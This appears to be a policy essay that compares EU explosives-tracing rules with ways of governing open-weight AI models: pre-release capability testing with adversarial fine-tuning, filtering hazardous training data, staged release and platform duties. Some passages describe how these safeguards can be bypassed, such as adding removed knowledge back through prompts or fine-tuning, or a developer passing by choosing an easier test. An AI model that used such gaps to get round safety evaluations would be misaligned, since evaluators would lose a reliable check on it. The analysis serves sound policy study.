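In March 2004 terrorists bombed trains in Madrid with explosives stolen from a quarry. The European Union responded with a tracing system that does not need to survive a blast. *Commission Directive 2008/43/EC* (2008) requires manufacturers and importers to print a unique code on their explosives. Switzerland later adopted these codes too. The code shows the country, the factory and the individual product, in characters that people can read and in a barcode. On detonating cord, it appears every five metres.

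Every company that handles the item must record the code, where it keeps the item and who receives it. It must also keep the records for ten years, test its system regularly and name someone the authorities can contact outside office hours. The directive exempts explosives mixed at the blasting site, which are the most common kind in Britain. Packaged explosives made up about 15% of the British market by volume.

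The European code can identify the single holder of an explosive before it is detonated, whereas a taggant gives an investigator a list of buyers afterwards. If a quarry's records show 40 cartridges and the store contains 38, the police can start looking for the missing two. If they find a cartridge in a suspect's garage, the code identifies the company that lost it. American police had already used coarser marks on packaging to trace recovered explosives 240 times in 1995.

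Companies originally had until April 2012 to comply with the system, but *Commission Directive 2012/4/EU* (2012) postponed marking by a year and record-keeping by three because the computer systems had taken longer to develop than expected. Warehouses also still held unmarked products with a long shelf life, and it was impractical to make companies keep two kinds of records. Aggregates Business, a trade magazine, told quarries to check that any stock they expected to keep beyond April 2015 carried a recorded code.

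Britain tried to estimate in advance whether the rules would be worth the money. The Health and Safety Executive's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Identification and Traceability of Explosives Regulations 2010* (2010) put the cost at £3.7 million to £3.8 million over 30 years. It could not estimate the benefit, because terrorist attacks were rare and the effect of better labels on them was indirect. Instead it calculated that the rules would break even if they had saved four lives by the fifteenth year. It valued each life at £1.5 million, for a total of £6 million, which is roughly the cost of the rules after discounting over 15 years.

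The later reviews did not establish whether the system had saved anyone. One of Britain's original criteria for success was that investigators could trace any lost or stolen British explosive to its last legal owner. The Health and Safety Executive's *Explosives Regulations (ER2014) Post Implementation Review (PIR) Report* (2019) gave no figures for explosives traced or thefts prevented. It relied largely on a survey advertised to more than 32,000 people, of whom 42 responded. Two businesses said in interviews that the tracing rules had cost them much more than the government predicted, but too few others supplied figures to support a new estimate. The agency's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Explosives Regulations 2014* (2024) had 24 responses and did not assess tracing separately. Both reviews recommended keeping the regulations.

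The European Commission's *Review of the exemptions on small articles* (2019) was narrower, examining only whether manufacturers could now fit the full code on very small or awkwardly shaped items. They could not, so the exemptions stayed. Europe has a working tracing system, but the reviews measure its benefit no better than the Swiss figures measure the benefit of taggants.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

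Explosives regulators know what dynamite can do before a factory makes it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to find out what the model can do. It must do this before release because it cannot recall the weights. One possible condition of release is that the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and withholds the weights if the results are too serious.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Users can fine-tune the model, so testing only the finished version would have been too lenient. OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could, training one version on biology problems with access to web browsing and another to solve hacking challenges. Even then, the model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight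 models. OpenAI released it that August.

Such a test can prevent a disaster, such as a model giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, whereas a watermark could only help identify the model afterwards. The fertiliser additive shows why the conditions of the test matter. A developer that tries only light fine-tuning may conclude that a model is safe when a better-funded user could make it dangerous. A model can also become more capable after release as people build better tools around it.

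Testing also requires someone to decide how much danger is acceptable. OpenAI set its own threshold and judged its own model. A legal condition would need a public threshold and an evaluator that the developer did not control. Otherwise, the developer could pass by choosing an easier test.

### Removing hazardous material from training

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

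The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one gained 48 points even after the removal. Without the removal, it would have gained 57.5 points. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement, but the model that people can download is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. Filtering at that stage probably did not remove what the base had already learned. Hacking is also hard to separate from ordinary programming, because someone who can find and fix a security flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs. Removing more material might also have made the model less useful to defenders.

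Filtering seems to work better on specialised knowledge, particularly when a developer does it from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text relevant to biological threats. The filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated tasks. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of text that had been removed, whereas text watermarks often fade within 1,500 steps. The two results are not directly comparable, but a plausible reason for the difference is that any new training can disturb a watermark, while restoring missing knowledge requires finding the right material and training the model on it.

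The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt. A developer therefore cannot rely on filtering alone if the model can search the web.

### Staged and gated access

Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro in stages. It offered the model through its own apps and paid online service in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. According to Raschka, it published them on that day. This gave Moonshot about a week and a half to correct or withdraw the model if users found a serious problem. Maier points out that nobody outside the company could check its test results during that time. A longer first stage, with access to the weights for independent evaluators, would have given Moonshot more time to respond to problems and allowed outsiders to check its results.

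A first stage might have caught the misuse of VibeVoice, an open model that turns text into realistic speech. Microsoft released it in August 2025 with an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark in the audio. The watermark did not prevent people from using the model in ways Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft took down the code in early September after discovering this, but users had already made copies and kept sharing them, so it could no longer prevent the misuse.

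Gated access suits a specialised model that a few hundred laboratories need, but the weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Gating mostly gains time, which security teams can use to fix vulnerable software. The delay does little against fraud or fake nudes, which will be just as easy once the weights are out.

### Duties on people who deploy models and spread content

The last approach regulates people who do something public with the weights, rather than the weights themselves. San Francisco's lawsuit against the operators of sites that make fake nudes is an example. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. The sites advertised what they did, so the city did not need a mark in the pictures.

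Platforms that carry the pictures now have duties too. The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike a marking law, the Act lets a victim have a picture removed without proving which model made it.

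However, these duties apply late. By the time a platform deletes a picture, the victim's classmates may have seen it. An operator whose site is closed can reopen it abroad under another name. The duties also don't reach someone who uses a model privately to write fraudulent letters, because there is no site to close or post to remove.

### What would be left for tracing

The alternatives suit different harms, and none of them covers everything.

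| Condition | Harms it suits best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Severe misuse that needs expert ability, such as biological weapons | Crimes that need only ordinary writing or image-making |
| Removing hazardous data | Misuse that depends on specialised knowledge | Skills that overlap with lawful work, such as hacking |
| Staged or gated access | Problems that early users can find, and attacks that defenders can prepare for | Misuse after the weights have spread |
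| Duties on deployers and platforms | Fake nudes and other harms that reach the public through a website | Private users and operators beyond the law's reach |

The largest gap is ordinary crime by an anonymous person. A model that can write to a customer on a bank's behalf can also write a fraudulent letter. No capability test would block the model's release for that reason, and no filter could remove the skill without ruining the model. Police can often follow the money or the account. If neither leads to the person, only tracing the model could help, and only if each recipient's copy carried its own mark.

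Tracing has a clearer advantage when a confidential model leaks. If a developer gives the weights to 30 testing laboratories and a copy appears on a public website, a capability test cannot show which laboratory it came from. Access logs may help, but all 30 had permission to download the files. If each laboratory's copy carries its own durable mark, the developer can find out whose copy leaked and stop sending that laboratory new models.
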